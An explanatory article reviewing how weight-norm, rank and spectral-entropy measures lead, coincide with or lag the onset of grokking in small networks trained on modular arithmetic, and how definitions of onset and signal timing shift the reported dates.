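# Complexity measures that track the onset of grokking

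## What is grokking, and when does a measure count as tracking its onset?

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early, performs no better than chance on unseen examples for many more training steps, and then begins to answer those correctly too, without any change to the training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic operations and named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. In one of their runs, on division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but held-out accuracy improved very little before step 100,000 and reached that level only near step 1,000,000.

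Researchers have since proposed a long list of quantities that change around that late rise. Many of them measure some form of complexity, such as how large the weights are, how many directions the network's matrices use, or how far a compression program can shrink the network. Some reportedly change thousands of steps before the rise and others thousands of steps after it. These differences are partly due to the networks and tasks studied, but a fair amount comes from how researchers define the rise and how they decide when a quantity has changed.

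### A run on modular addition

Modular addition is the standard test task. The network is given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is a fixed prime, and must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by p, written (a + b) mod p. With p = 113, the pair 100 and 20 gives 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, so an experimenter can train on some of them and test on all the rest. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the other 8,940 or so. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes before 6.

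Their network was a small transformer with a single layer. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. The network turns an input into an output through a series of multiplications and simple non-linear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which start out random. At each training step, a program called the optimizer computes the training loss, a single number for the error on the training pairs, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

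A second rule, weight decay, shrinks every weight a little at each step, regardless of the error. Common settings for this task multiply each weight by 0.999 per step, which Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, calculate reduces the random starting weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000. Weights stay large only where the training loss keeps rebuilding them. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data their networks needed, compared with most other changes they tried. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure toward small weights.

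In that transformer, training accuracy reaches 100% early in the run while test accuracy stays low. After around 10,000 steps, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. The memorization step is the first step at which training accuracy is near perfect (Mehendale and Chopra set the threshold at 99%), and the onset is the first step at which test accuracy crosses a stated threshold. The plateau is the period between them, and its length is hard to predict from the early part of a run. Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 similar transformers on addition modulo 97, varying only the random seed. All 30 had memorized the training pairs by step 250. The onset came between steps 6,500 and 21,000 in 29 of them, and the other had not generalized when training stopped at step 25,000.

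A network's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions, by factors called its singular values. A matrix with a hundred similar singular values acts about equally in a hundred directions, but if ten are large and the other ninety are close to zero, it acts almost entirely in ten. Several of the proposed measures summarize this distribution, because the large singular values tend to be concentrated in fewer directions around the time a network generalizes.

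### Why watch anything other than test accuracy?

During the plateau, training accuracy is at its ceiling and training loss can barely fall further. Xu (2026) observes in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network in this state may be about to generalize or may never do so. Test accuracy is also nearly flat, even in runs that later generalize, and Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) set out to get around this problem in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*.

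One could wait for grokking and keep testing, but that requires test labels, which are easy to compute for modular addition and may not be available for other tasks. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that language models have a similar problem, because the test loss measures word-by-word agreement with a reference answer, while the tasks people care about depend on meaning, and some, such as writing code, have no reference answer.

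Waiting for a network to generalize also takes computation. Power and colleagues found that on one task, composing permutations of five objects, each percentage point of training data removed lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50% when the training set held 25 to 30% of the examples. Compounded over those five points, the median time becomes five to eight times as long. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) tracks how far apart the classes lie inside the network relative to the scatter within each class, and reports that stopping a run when this signal fires saves 18.6% of training on average.

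There is also a scientific motive, because we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a sudden jump is the end of a slow process or a lucky accident. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, using a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of n signs, each plus or minus one, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. A guess that gets all but one of the positions right still does no better than chance, so accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps, which looks much like blind search.

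Barak and colleagues found evidence that training was not a blind search. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million trials no network finished much sooner than usual. They proposed that there must be "progress measures", numbers computed from the current state of training that predict how long success will take. Their example was the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. It grew steadily through the plateau and behaved differently when the network trained on pure noise. Most of these experiments drew fresh examples at every step, so there was no training set to memorize and no grokking in the strict sense. Grokking did appear when they used a small, fixed training set.

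Nanda and colleagues applied the idea of a hidden progress measure to modular addition and set stricter criteria. The measure should change before the transition, vary more smoothly than accuracy, and be causally linked to the transition. The causal link matters for explaining grokking but is not needed to predict it, since a by-product of the process would work just as well if it reliably changed first.

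### Leading, coincident and lagging

A measure's lead time is the onset step minus the step at which its signal appears. It is positive if the signal appears before the onset and negative if it appears after. A coincident signature changes together with test accuracy, and a lagging signature changes only after the onset.

A leading indicator must give its signal before the onset, and must do so rarely or never in runs that memorize the training data without ever generalizing. For example, the step counter passes 5,000 at least 1,500 steps before every onset in the 29 transformers above, but it is useless as an indicator because it also passes 5,000 in the failed run. Testing an indicator therefore requires runs that never generalize as negative controls, to count its false alarms.

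"Never generalize" always means "did not generalize within the training budget". Mehendale and Chopra state this explicitly and set the limit at 25,000 steps for their main transformer runs. Under that limit, the division run of Power and colleagues would have counted as a failure to generalize.

Work on detecting grokking often conflates three tasks: predicting whether a run will generalize, predicting when it will, and recognizing afterwards that it has. A measure might perfectly separate successful runs from failures by step 1,000 without indicating whether onset will come at step 6,500 or step 21,000. Wang and colleagues distinguish the first two tasks by scoring whole runs separately from short windows within a run. A signature that lags onset fails at both prediction tasks but can still be useful for recognizing generalization afterwards, particularly when test labels are missing. Truong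 (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, makes a related distinction between forward detection, which looks for a coming transition, and a backward audit, which checks whether a structural reading taken at the transition had settled.

### How definitions move the dates

Studies disagree on where the onset is. Truong puts it at 90% test accuracy, taking the median over several runs, Mehendale and Chopra at 95%, and Wang and colleagues at 99%. Xu requires 98% at three consecutive evaluations, because at high learning rates accuracy can cross the threshold repeatedly without stabilizing. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth S-shaped curve to accuracy over the whole run and use its midpoint. The midpoint is less sensitive to noise than a single threshold crossing, and a poor fit shows that the accuracy curve was not S-shaped.

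In the multilayer perceptrons that Mehendale and Chopra trained besides their transformers, a midpoint rule would place the onset more than 2,000 steps earlier than the 95% rule. The average test accuracy of these simpler networks is 37% at step 10,000, 67% at step 11,000 and 95.7% at step 12,500. Interpolation puts the 50% crossing near step 10,400, while the 95% onset falls on average at step 12,633. Since the networks reach 99% training accuracy only at about step 9,100, the midpoint rule would also cut the delay after memorization from 3,500 steps to about 1,300.

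The measured onset also depends on whether one uses the accuracy or the loss curve. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) plots both for the same run. Test accuracy stays flat and then jumps, while test loss changes from the start. According to *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), test loss usually falls at first, rises, and then drops rapidly as the network groks. In Power and colleagues' division run, test loss turned downward at about step 100,000, a tenth of the steps it took to reach nearly perfect accuracy.

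*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) describes an exactly solvable case in which a linear model learns to copy another linear model. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff ε. For large samples, the accuracy is then erf(√(ε/2L)), where L is the loss and erf is a standard S-shaped function. Accuracy reaches 50% when the loss falls to 2.2ε and 95% when it falls to 0.26ε. If the loss halves every 1,000 steps, these two thresholds are about 3,100 steps apart. Making the cutoff ten times stricter delays both by another 3,300 steps, even though the weights follow exactly the same path. Nothing special happens to the loss when accuracy jumps. This is an extreme case, and networks trained on modular addition do reorganize internally, but any measured onset time still depends partly on the cutoff and accuracy threshold the experimenter chooses.

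The date of a measure's signal is just as open. It could be the first visible change, the peak, the steepest change, or the step at which the measure settles. Take an invented run with these readings:

| Step | Test accuracy | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1% | 40 |
| 7,000 | 2% | 42 |
| 8,000 | 10% | 46 |
| 9,000 | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 44 |
| 11,000 | 96% | 28 |
| 12,000 | 99% | 18 |
| 14,000 | 100% | 12 |
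| 16,000 | 100% | 10 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 10 |

The measure first rises by 5% at step 7,000 and peaks at step 9,000. Its steepest fall ends at step 11,000, and it comes within 10% of its final value at step 16,000. The lead times, in steps, are then:

| Onset rule | First change | Peak | Steepest fall | Settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (step 9,000) | +2,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −7,000 |
| 90% (step 10,000) | +3,000 | +1,000 | −1,000 | −6,000 |
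| 95% (step 11,000) | +4,000 | +2,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| 99% (step 12,000) | +5,000 | +3,000 | +1,000 | −4,000 |

Whether the steepest fall lags, coincides with or leads onset depends only on the accuracy threshold. The peak comes 2,000 steps before the 95% onset, but test accuracy is already at 50% by then, so anyone with test labels could see the rise without the measure. A stricter threshold lengthens every lead in this way, so it helps to know the test accuracy at the time of the signal.

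Real measurements show the same spread. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, effective rank (a soft count of the directions a matrix uses) starts to fall on average 1,888 steps before the 95% onset and falls fastest 905 steps after it. In 28 of 29 runs, the fall starts only once test accuracy has passed 10%. Truong dates a similar fall by when it settles. The delay after the onset is between 0.65 and 1.46 times the onset step, depending on how close to the final value counts as settled.

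Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, warn that a measure can appear to lead accuracy only because its threshold is easier to reach. They therefore date both by the same rule, using the step at which each has covered a fraction u of the way from its level before the transition to its level afterwards. Over 12 runs on modular arithmetic, a measure of how concentrated the singular values are had a modest lead over accuracy at all three values of u, with medians of 330, 360 and 390 steps at u = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, though two runs never reached the 0.9 threshold.

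In the invented run, with u = 0.8, the rule dates the change in accuracy to step 10,000 and the change in the measure to step 14,000, a lag of 4,000 steps. It ignores the measure's early climb from 40 to 50 because that climb goes in the wrong direction, even if it is the informative part. The rule also requires the final level, which is unknown during the run. Dating the measure by when it settles has the same problem, and a peak or a steepest fall can be confirmed only after more of the curve has been recorded.

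A live alarm can use only the readings taken so far. Xu's alarm fires when the measure exceeds both a fixed minimum and ten times the median of its first three readings, while Golwala uses a threshold of 2.5 times a baseline. The choice of multiple partly determines how early the alarm fires. Wang and colleagues first required the measure to reach ten times the baseline in two successive windows, then required it to cross five times the baseline only once. The median lead rose from 1,068 steps to 1,774, but the alarm also fired in more of the runs that never grokked.

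## Does the size of the weights give notice of generalization?

The weight norm is the simplest of the proposed measures. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a network with the three weights 2, −1 and 2 has a norm of 3. This total norm grows with the number of weights, so some researchers divide it by the square root of that number to get the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which describes the size of a typical weight. In a network with a million weights, an RMS norm of 0.02 corresponds to a total norm of 20. Neither version requires data, labelled or not, and Golwala found that computing the norm takes about a tenth as long as one training step.

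### A threshold that would work as a clock

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made the weight norm the first general candidate in *Omnigrok*. They argued that solutions that generalize lie mostly where the norm is near some critical value w_c, while solutions that only fit the training data are plentiful above it. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds an overfitting solution. The training loss is then close to zero, so almost the only influence on the weights is weight decay, which shrinks the norm exponentially as w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−γt), where w₀ is the starting norm and γ is the strength of the decay. The norm therefore reaches w_c after about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps.

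If this account were complete, anyone who knew the critical norm w_c could calculate the time remaining before a network generalizes. With weight decay that multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step, a common setting, a network at twice the critical norm would generalize after ln(2)/0.001, or about 693, steps.

Experiments matched several of the predictions. In a small task where one network learned to copy another, Liu and colleagues found that the time to 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, but the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. They found the same inverse relation for a transformer on addition modulo 113, over roughly two orders of magnitude. The transformer's weight norm rose at first, peaked while the network was overfitting, and fell below its starting value as the network generalized. When they started the transformer at 0.8 times its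 usual norm and kept the norm fixed, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

Weight decay alone does not explain the timing on modular addition, however, because the training loss keeps rebuilding some of the weights. Unopposed decay would shrink these weights to less than a ten-thousandth of their size in the time that the transformer of Nanda and colleagues takes to generalize. Liu and colleagues account for this on arithmetic tasks by describing the weights as drifting slowly along a boundary where the loss partly cancels the decay. Nanda and colleagues found that each phase of their run matched an inflection point in the weight norm, but they had no rule for predicting the transition.

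### When does the norm fall?

Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, compared the norm of the weights with test accuracy on addition modulo 113 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On both, the norm usually started to fall before the rapid rise in test accuracy. They called the fall a sufficient but not necessary condition for grokking, and noted that its timing matched test accuracy poorly.

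Golwala found the opposite order on multiplication modulo 97. The alarm fires when the norm, summed over the network's separate weight arrays, drops below 75% of its value at step 3,000. In all eight runs, it fired 200 to 900 steps after the 95% onset, with an average delay of 450 steps.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) recorded the RMS weight norm when networks trained on addition modulo 97 first reached 99% test accuracy. Across five networks of width 512, with one run each, it averaged 0.0219 with a standard deviation of 0.0032.

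| Source and task | Event | Timing relative to onset |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Huang, addition and MNIST | Start of the fall | Usually before |
| Golwala, multiplication | Fall to 75% of the step-3,000 value | 200 to 900 steps after |
| Golwala, permutations of five objects | Fall to 75% of the step-3,000 value | 12,600 steps before |
| Manir and Rupa, addition | Level at 99% test accuracy | At onset, by definition |

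The choice of event is enough to reconcile these results on modular arithmetic. Tan and Huang's transformer for addition and Golwala's default transformer are almost the same size, and both trained on 30% of the pairs. The norm can start falling during the plateau and lose a quarter of its value only after test accuracy has passed 95%. The later event seems tied to generalization on these tasks, which makes it a reasonable lagging signature. When Golwala cut the training share to 20%, the onset moved to step 15,800 and the alarm to step 16,900.

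The choice of event can't explain the result on the permutation task, because Golwala used the same alarm there. It fired at step 7,600, which was 12,600 steps before the onset at step 20,200. Golwala's commentary places the change in the norm near step 12,500, but that figure appears to be the lead, not the step at which the norm changed. This was a single run of a larger network, but it shows that a threshold tuned on multiplication may mean something quite different on another task.

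The norm starts to fall earlier, but this first decrease is a much less specific sign of generalization. In all six networks whose norms Manir and Rupa tracked, the norm fell from initialization, so a rule that waits for the first decrease would signal generalization before the networks had memorized their training data. None of these three studies gives a false-alarm rate for the norm, and weight decay can shrink the weights of a network that never generalizes.

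Another possible signal is the norm reaching a particular level. In five of Manir and Rupa's networks, the norm at the onset of generalization ranged from 0.0160 to 0.0254, so the highest was 59% above the lowest. A sixth network, of width 256, generalized at 0.0695. They concluded that width sets the threshold and that other choices affect how quickly the norm reaches it. Their main example compares two activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers. A ReLU network and a GELU network generalized at similar norms, 0.0219 and 0.0225, but the ReLU network took 180,000 steps after memorization and the GELU network took 26,000. The two runs also differed in weight decay. A GELU network with the same weight decay as the ReLU network took 54,000 steps, so the activation function accounts for a factor of 3.3 in the delay, rather than the 6.9 they report.

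Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found a much narrower range of norms at onset by changing fewer things at once. On addition modulo 59, the total norm at the 90% onset stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share went from 30% to 65% of the pairs. But it rose from 49 to 63 when they reduced weight decay by a factor of ten, and from 42 to 67 when the modulus went from 29 to 97. One would therefore have to train a very similar network until it generalized to know which norm to look for.

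Even a well-calibrated level of the norm is a poor predictor of when generalization will occur, because the norm changes slowly while test accuracy rises quickly. In the same experiments, the norm fell only from 55.0 to 54.2 as test accuracy rose from 80% to 95%. A 2% error in the assumed level is larger than that entire change.

### Networks that generalize while the norm rises

A network can generalize late without its weight norm falling, so a measure that relies on a fall can miss the onset of grokking. The clearest example is in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the 529 pairs, using plain gradient descent on the squared error and no weight decay. It generalized late, and its norm increased during training. The norm also increased in a polynomial regression task without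 weight decay.

The proposed explanation is that large starting weights keep the network's internal features almost fixed early in training. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant has the same effect. On MNIST, changing only this multiplier eliminated the delay in generalization. Two networks can therefore start with the same norm and take very different times to generalize.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) trained deep networks on real-world data with cross-entropy loss and observed grokking outside the expected range of weight norms. According to Truong and colleagues, the datasets were MNIST and a collection of IMDb film reviews, and grokking occurred even without weight decay and with a rising norm.

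MNIST can also give the opposite result under the same type of loss. In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026), a network trained on only 200 images, with starting weights scaled up by a factor of 100, generalized entirely through a decrease in its norm. This is a rather extreme starting point, so it would be surprising if shrinking the weights did not help.

There are other reasons to be careful with MNIST. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the setup used by Liu and colleagues, which enlarges the starting weights and trains on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. The network's test accuracy ends near 80%, while a support vector machine, a much older method, gets close to 98%. Chou and colleagues found that the network's internal features got worse before the late rise in accuracy, and that its final layer was overfitting.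 Under standard training, the delay disappeared. Tan and Huang used the same MNIST setup, so their result on modular addition is more informative than their result on MNIST.

The third counterexample involves very small training sets. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the pairs for arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a second network, the student, on arithmetic modulo 107, partly by having it imitate the first network's output probabilities. With 20% of the pairs and no weight decay, the student generalized while its weight norm kept rising. Without a teacher, networks given 20% of the pairs did not generalize in 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

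This is good evidence that a network can generalize with a large and growing norm. It is weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the labels do not and the student generalized quickly. With 30% of the pairs, where ordinary grokking is possible, a network with neither a teacher nor weight decay had not generalized after 15,000 iterations. The modulo 23 network remains the most direct counterexample because it learned from labels alone.

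### Holding the norm fixed

These observations don't show whether the norm affects when a network generalizes or just changes alongside generalization. Truong and colleagues tested this by controlling the norm directly. Their main network was a multilayer perceptron with a hidden layer of 256 units, trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59. They first trained it without controlling the norm, which was 54.6 when test accuracy reached 90%. They then retrained it from the same starting weights on the same pairs. Starting at a fixed step after memorization, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every training step, so that the total norm returned to a chosen multiple ρ of 54.6. Individual layers could still grow or shrink relative to each other.

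At a learning rate of 0.001, with 16 runs per setting, the results were:

| Multiple ρ | Norm held at | Median onset step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

A finer sweep showed that the onset time grows roughly as e^(7.6ρ) for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, so raising the norm by a tenth of its reference value slightly more than doubles the time. Above that range the growth slows, and at ρ = 1.30 the network generalized in about 70% of the time the formula predicts. The learning rate had a smaller effect. Increasing it eightfold shortened the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm, while the time differed by a factor of 19 between the top and bottom rows of the table.

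The constant rescaling did not appear to slow learning by itself, since at ρ = 1.00 the network generalized about as fast as it did when training freely. Truong and colleagues also tried rescaling the weights only once, at the start of training. This moved the onset of generalization by no more than about 15%, because training soon brought the norm back. The speed-up at low norms was no different from the effect of stronger weight decay, but the delay at high norms was, since no weight decay setting kept the norm that high.

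These results rule out a fixed weight-norm threshold for this network. All 16 runs with the norm held at 62.8 generalized, even though the norm never fell to 54.6. The nearly constant norm seen in free training is the value to which weight decay has typically lowered the norm by the time the network generalizes.

This also makes the counterexamples without weight decay less puzzling. A norm that stays high can slow generalization without preventing it, and a short experiment may not show whether generalization is delayed or absent. At ρ = 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.001, none of the 16 runs generalized within 20,000 steps, so stopping there would have meant recording them all as failures. However, this experiment doesn't reproduce those counterexamples. Rescaling removes any growth in the norm, whereas nothing limited that growth in the modulo 23 network, which also used a different loss.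 The delay law is compatible with such runs but can't predict when they will generalize.

A network can generalize while its norm stays constant, which is a bigger problem for using the norm as an indicator. In these runs, the norm strongly affected when generalization began but gave no warning that it was approaching. A low norm was also not sufficient for generalization. On addition modulo 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 memorized the training pairs but failed to generalize within the budget, so an alarm set just below the usual onset norm would have gone off falsely.

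The law also depends on the architecture. In a small attention network, the kind of network transformers are built from, the exponent was about 15, so raising the norm by a tenth of its reference value made the delay nearly five times as long. This network had no layer normalization, a step in most transformers that rescales the internal signals to a standard size. With layer normalization, the total norm at onset varied by 15 to 17% across training shares, and holding any one group of weights at a high norm made the delay at most about twice as long. Only the norm of the final matrix, which produces the scores for the possible answers, stayed nearly constant at onset.

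Manir and Rupa's figures fit this pattern. Of their five networks of width 512, the two transformers, which use layer normalization, had the highest and lowest onset norms. The three multilayer perceptrons, which do not use it, had onset norms between 0.0219 and 0.0236. However, the transformers also differed fivefold in weight decay, which could have separated their norms even without layer normalization.

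### The same predictions at a different size

Layer normalization is one case of a more general problem, which is that the norm can change a lot without changing the network's predictions. This also happens in a network that has no biases (the constants that many networks add at each layer) and whose only non-linear step is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the first layer's output by c, the second layer's by c², and the output after L layers by c^L. Every answer's score is multiplied by the same factor, so the highest score stays highest and no prediction changes.

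For example, suppose a network with two hidden units receives the input (3, 1). One unit adds the two numbers to give 4, and the other subtracts the second from the first to give 2. If the output layer passes these on unchanged, answer A scores 4 and answer B scores 2. The weights are five 1s, one −1 and two 0s, so the norm is √6, or about 2.45. Halving every weight halves the norm to about 1.22 and divides the scores by four, to 1 and 0.5, so the network still chooses A.

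The network does become less confident, with the softmax probability of A dropping from 88% to 62%. This changes the cross-entropy loss and therefore later training, which is one reason the norm can influence the speed of learning. It also means that, without weight decay, a network that already answers every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss just by enlarging its weights.

The norm can change even when the scores and probabilities stay the same. In this example, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves the scores at 4 and 2 but raises the norm from 2.45 to 4.06. Measures that use the relative sizes of a matrix's singular values avoid this problem, because multiplying a matrix by c multiplies all its singular values by c and leaves their proportions unchanged.

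## Does the rank of a network fall before it generalizes or after?

The relative sizes of a matrix's singular values show how many directions it uses. The simplest count is the exact rank, the number of singular values above zero. Training almost never brings a singular value to exactly zero, so the exact rank of a trained matrix usually stays at its maximum. Researchers instead use counts that discount small singular values, and they report that these fall anywhere from about 1,000 steps before generalization to 27,000 steps after it.

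### Soft counts of rank

To compute the effective rank of a matrix, we divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of their entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is larger the more evenly the shares are spread. A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of exactly k. Mehendale and Chopra use this version. Truong squares the singular values before computing the shares, which gives the large ones more influence. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square.

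For a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the counts are:

| Count | Shares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | none | four values above zero | 4 |
| Effective rank | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | e^1.213 | 3.36 |
| Effective rank, squared values | 0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045 | e^0.823 | 2.28 |
| Stable rank | none | 22 / 16 | 1.38 |

The counts differ more when a matrix has many weak directions left over from random initialization. With ten singular values of 1 and fifty of 0.1, the effective rank is 32, the squared version is 13, and the stable rank is 10.5. If weight decay then removes the fifty weak directions, all three fall to 10, but the unsquared effective rank falls by far the most.

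Effective rank can also fall without any direction disappearing. If the largest value in the table's example grows from 4 to 8 and the others stay the same, the effective rank drops from 3.36 to 2.67. A falling effective rank may therefore mean that weak directions are shrinking or that strong ones are growing.

### The reported dates

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reports that rank falls at the same time as the network generalizes. On both modular arithmetic and image classification, validation loss dropped as all the weight matrices became low-rank together. Neither happened without enough weight decay, and networks trained on random labels ended with high-rank matrices.

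Truong disputes that the rank falls at the same time as the network generalizes. In the main experiments, Truong trained a multilayer perceptron on arithmetic modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the total weight norm at various multiples of its usual onset value, and tracked the embedding, the matrix that turns each input symbol into a list of coordinates. At the 90% onset, the embedding's effective rank was still three to five times its final value. It came close to that final value a median of 18,000 steps after the onset on addition and 17,000 on multiplication.

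The lag in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers is much shorter, at 905 steps, measured on the input matrix of the multilayer-perceptron block. Across the 29 runs that grokked, the timing of the steepest fall had a correlation of 0.99 with the timing of the onset.

In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025), the embedding's rank barely changed. The next matrix lost rank early, while the training loss was falling, held steady, and then lost rank again as the network grokked. The rank of the two matrices' product fell in every setup.

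Two other studies measured activations, the numbers a network computes internally for a given input. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) took the activations just before the output layer of a one-layer transformer and computed the share of their variance in each direction. They divided the entropy of these shares by ln d, its maximum for d directions, to get a number between 0 and 1. This number dropped rapidly an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%.

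In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) found a less orderly pattern in deep multilayer perceptrons, whose test accuracy improved in several surges. The rank of the activations fell from the start of training, began to rise at the first surge, and fell again with the second. They also found deeper networks more prone to grokking, but Manir and Rupa found no steady trend with depth. Four of five networks grokked at depth 2, none at depth 4, and three of five at depth 8, where they had added shortcut connections and layer normalization. Rank patterns found at one depth may therefore not hold at another.

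| Source | Object | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, transformer | Activations | Rapid drop in entropy | 1,020 steps before 99% |
| Yunis | All weight matrices | Fall to low rank | With the drop in validation loss |
| Fan and colleagues, deep perceptron | Activations | Rise, then second fall | With the first and second surges |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Block input matrix | Steepest fall | 905 steps after 95% |
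| Mehendale and Chopra, perceptron | First-layer matrix | Fall to 99% of its peak | 6,367 steps after 95% |
| Truong, perceptron | Embedding | Settling | 18,000 steps after 90% |
| Truong, transformer | Embedding | Settling | About 27,000 steps after 90% |
| AlquBoj and colleagues, perceptron | Embedding | None | Largely stable |

### How far definitions explain the disagreement

The choice of which event to measure explains the largest gap. A matrix's rank can fall fastest near the onset and still take tens of thousands of steps to settle. Mehendale and Chopra also stopped training their transformers at step 25,000, so they could not have seen a delay of 27,000 steps.

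The threshold for the onset matters much less. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, average test accuracy was 82% at 500 steps before the 95% onset, so a 90% threshold would have moved the onset by fewer than 500 steps. A shift of that size is a sizeable fraction of a 905-step lag but negligible for an 18,000-step lag.

Normalization doesn't explain the gap either. The unsquared count is more sensitive to weak leftover directions and should therefore take longer to settle, but Truong's squared version gives the later date. Truong also compared several counts on the same runs of addition under ordinary weight decay. At the onset, effective rank was 2.5 to 2.6 times its final value, a related count called the participation ratio was 2.2 times, and stable rank was 1.4 to 1.7 times. All of these counts fell after the onset, but the choice of count affects the size of the fall and can affect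 when it starts. In Mehendale and Chopra's perceptrons, stable rank peaked near the onset, thousands of steps before effective rank began to decline.

A less obvious choice is where to start measuring the fall, which can change whether most of it appears to come before or after generalization. The random initial weights spread over all directions, so weight decay lowers the effective rank just by erasing them. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, this took the block input matrix to about 60% of its initial effective rank, whether or not the network later grokked. Measured from the first step, about 68% of the matrix's fall came before the onset. Measured from step 4,000, when most of the random weights had gone, the share was 37%.

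Measured from the first step, as Truong does, the embedding of a transformer without layer normalization had completed 87% of its compression by the onset of grokking. The embeddings in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, which also lacked layer normalization, had completed 78%. The two studies therefore agree fairly well when they measure the same matrix from the same starting point, even though the main dates they report are far apart.

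The activation entropy fits this pattern too. The eigenvalues of the activations' covariance are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred activation matrix, so raising d to the power of the normalized entropy gives an effective rank of Truong's squared kind. With d = 128, the average entropy was about 0.78 at the start, 0.609 at the onset and 0.570 at the end, giving effective ranks of about 44, 19 and 16. Roughly 88% of the fall in effective rank came before the onset. The activations do not appear to follow a very different course from the embeddings, and the 1,020-step lead comes mostly from comparing the date of a rapid drop with a late onset, set at 99%.

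### Is the entropy drop a warning?

Truong and colleagues define the drop as the first time the entropy falls by more than 0.05 within a window of about 1,000 steps. They also describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that the entropy crosses before generalization, but this number is the average entropy at the onset itself across ten runs, which ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. If the entropy fell steadily in the run with the highest value, it could not have reached 0.609 before the onset. The 1,020-step lead therefore applies to the rapid drop, not to the threshold.

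Even that lead may be of little use to anyone who has test labels. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy passed 50% an average of about 1,060 steps before it reached 95%. If accuracy rose at a similar pace in the entropy runs, the networks were already answering at least half of the test pairs correctly when the drop came. The rule also worked less well on composing permutations of five objects, detecting a drop before onset in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the task's short training time, which made a 1,000-step window too coarse.

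Truong and colleagues also used the entropy to forecast the time remaining before grokking, with the formula 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65 steps, where H is the current normalized entropy. At H = 0.659 it predicts about 1,750 more steps, but the 95% range for an individual run is roughly 6,000 steps either way. The formula explains 54% of the variation in remaining time. They report a mean error of 4.1% and an advance warning of 12,370 steps, but the error is for a forecast made one step before the onset. The warning time is counted from when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true onset, which can be identified only after the run has grokked.

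In the same study, entropy also collapsed without generalization. A multilayer perceptron memorized addition modulo 41 within 500 steps, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy was still near zero after 80,000 steps. An entropy threshold of 0.609 would therefore have given a false alarm. Truong and colleagues suggest that perceptrons lack an architectural bias toward the right features, but Mehendale and Chopra's perceptrons did grok on addition, so the architecture cannot be the whole reason.

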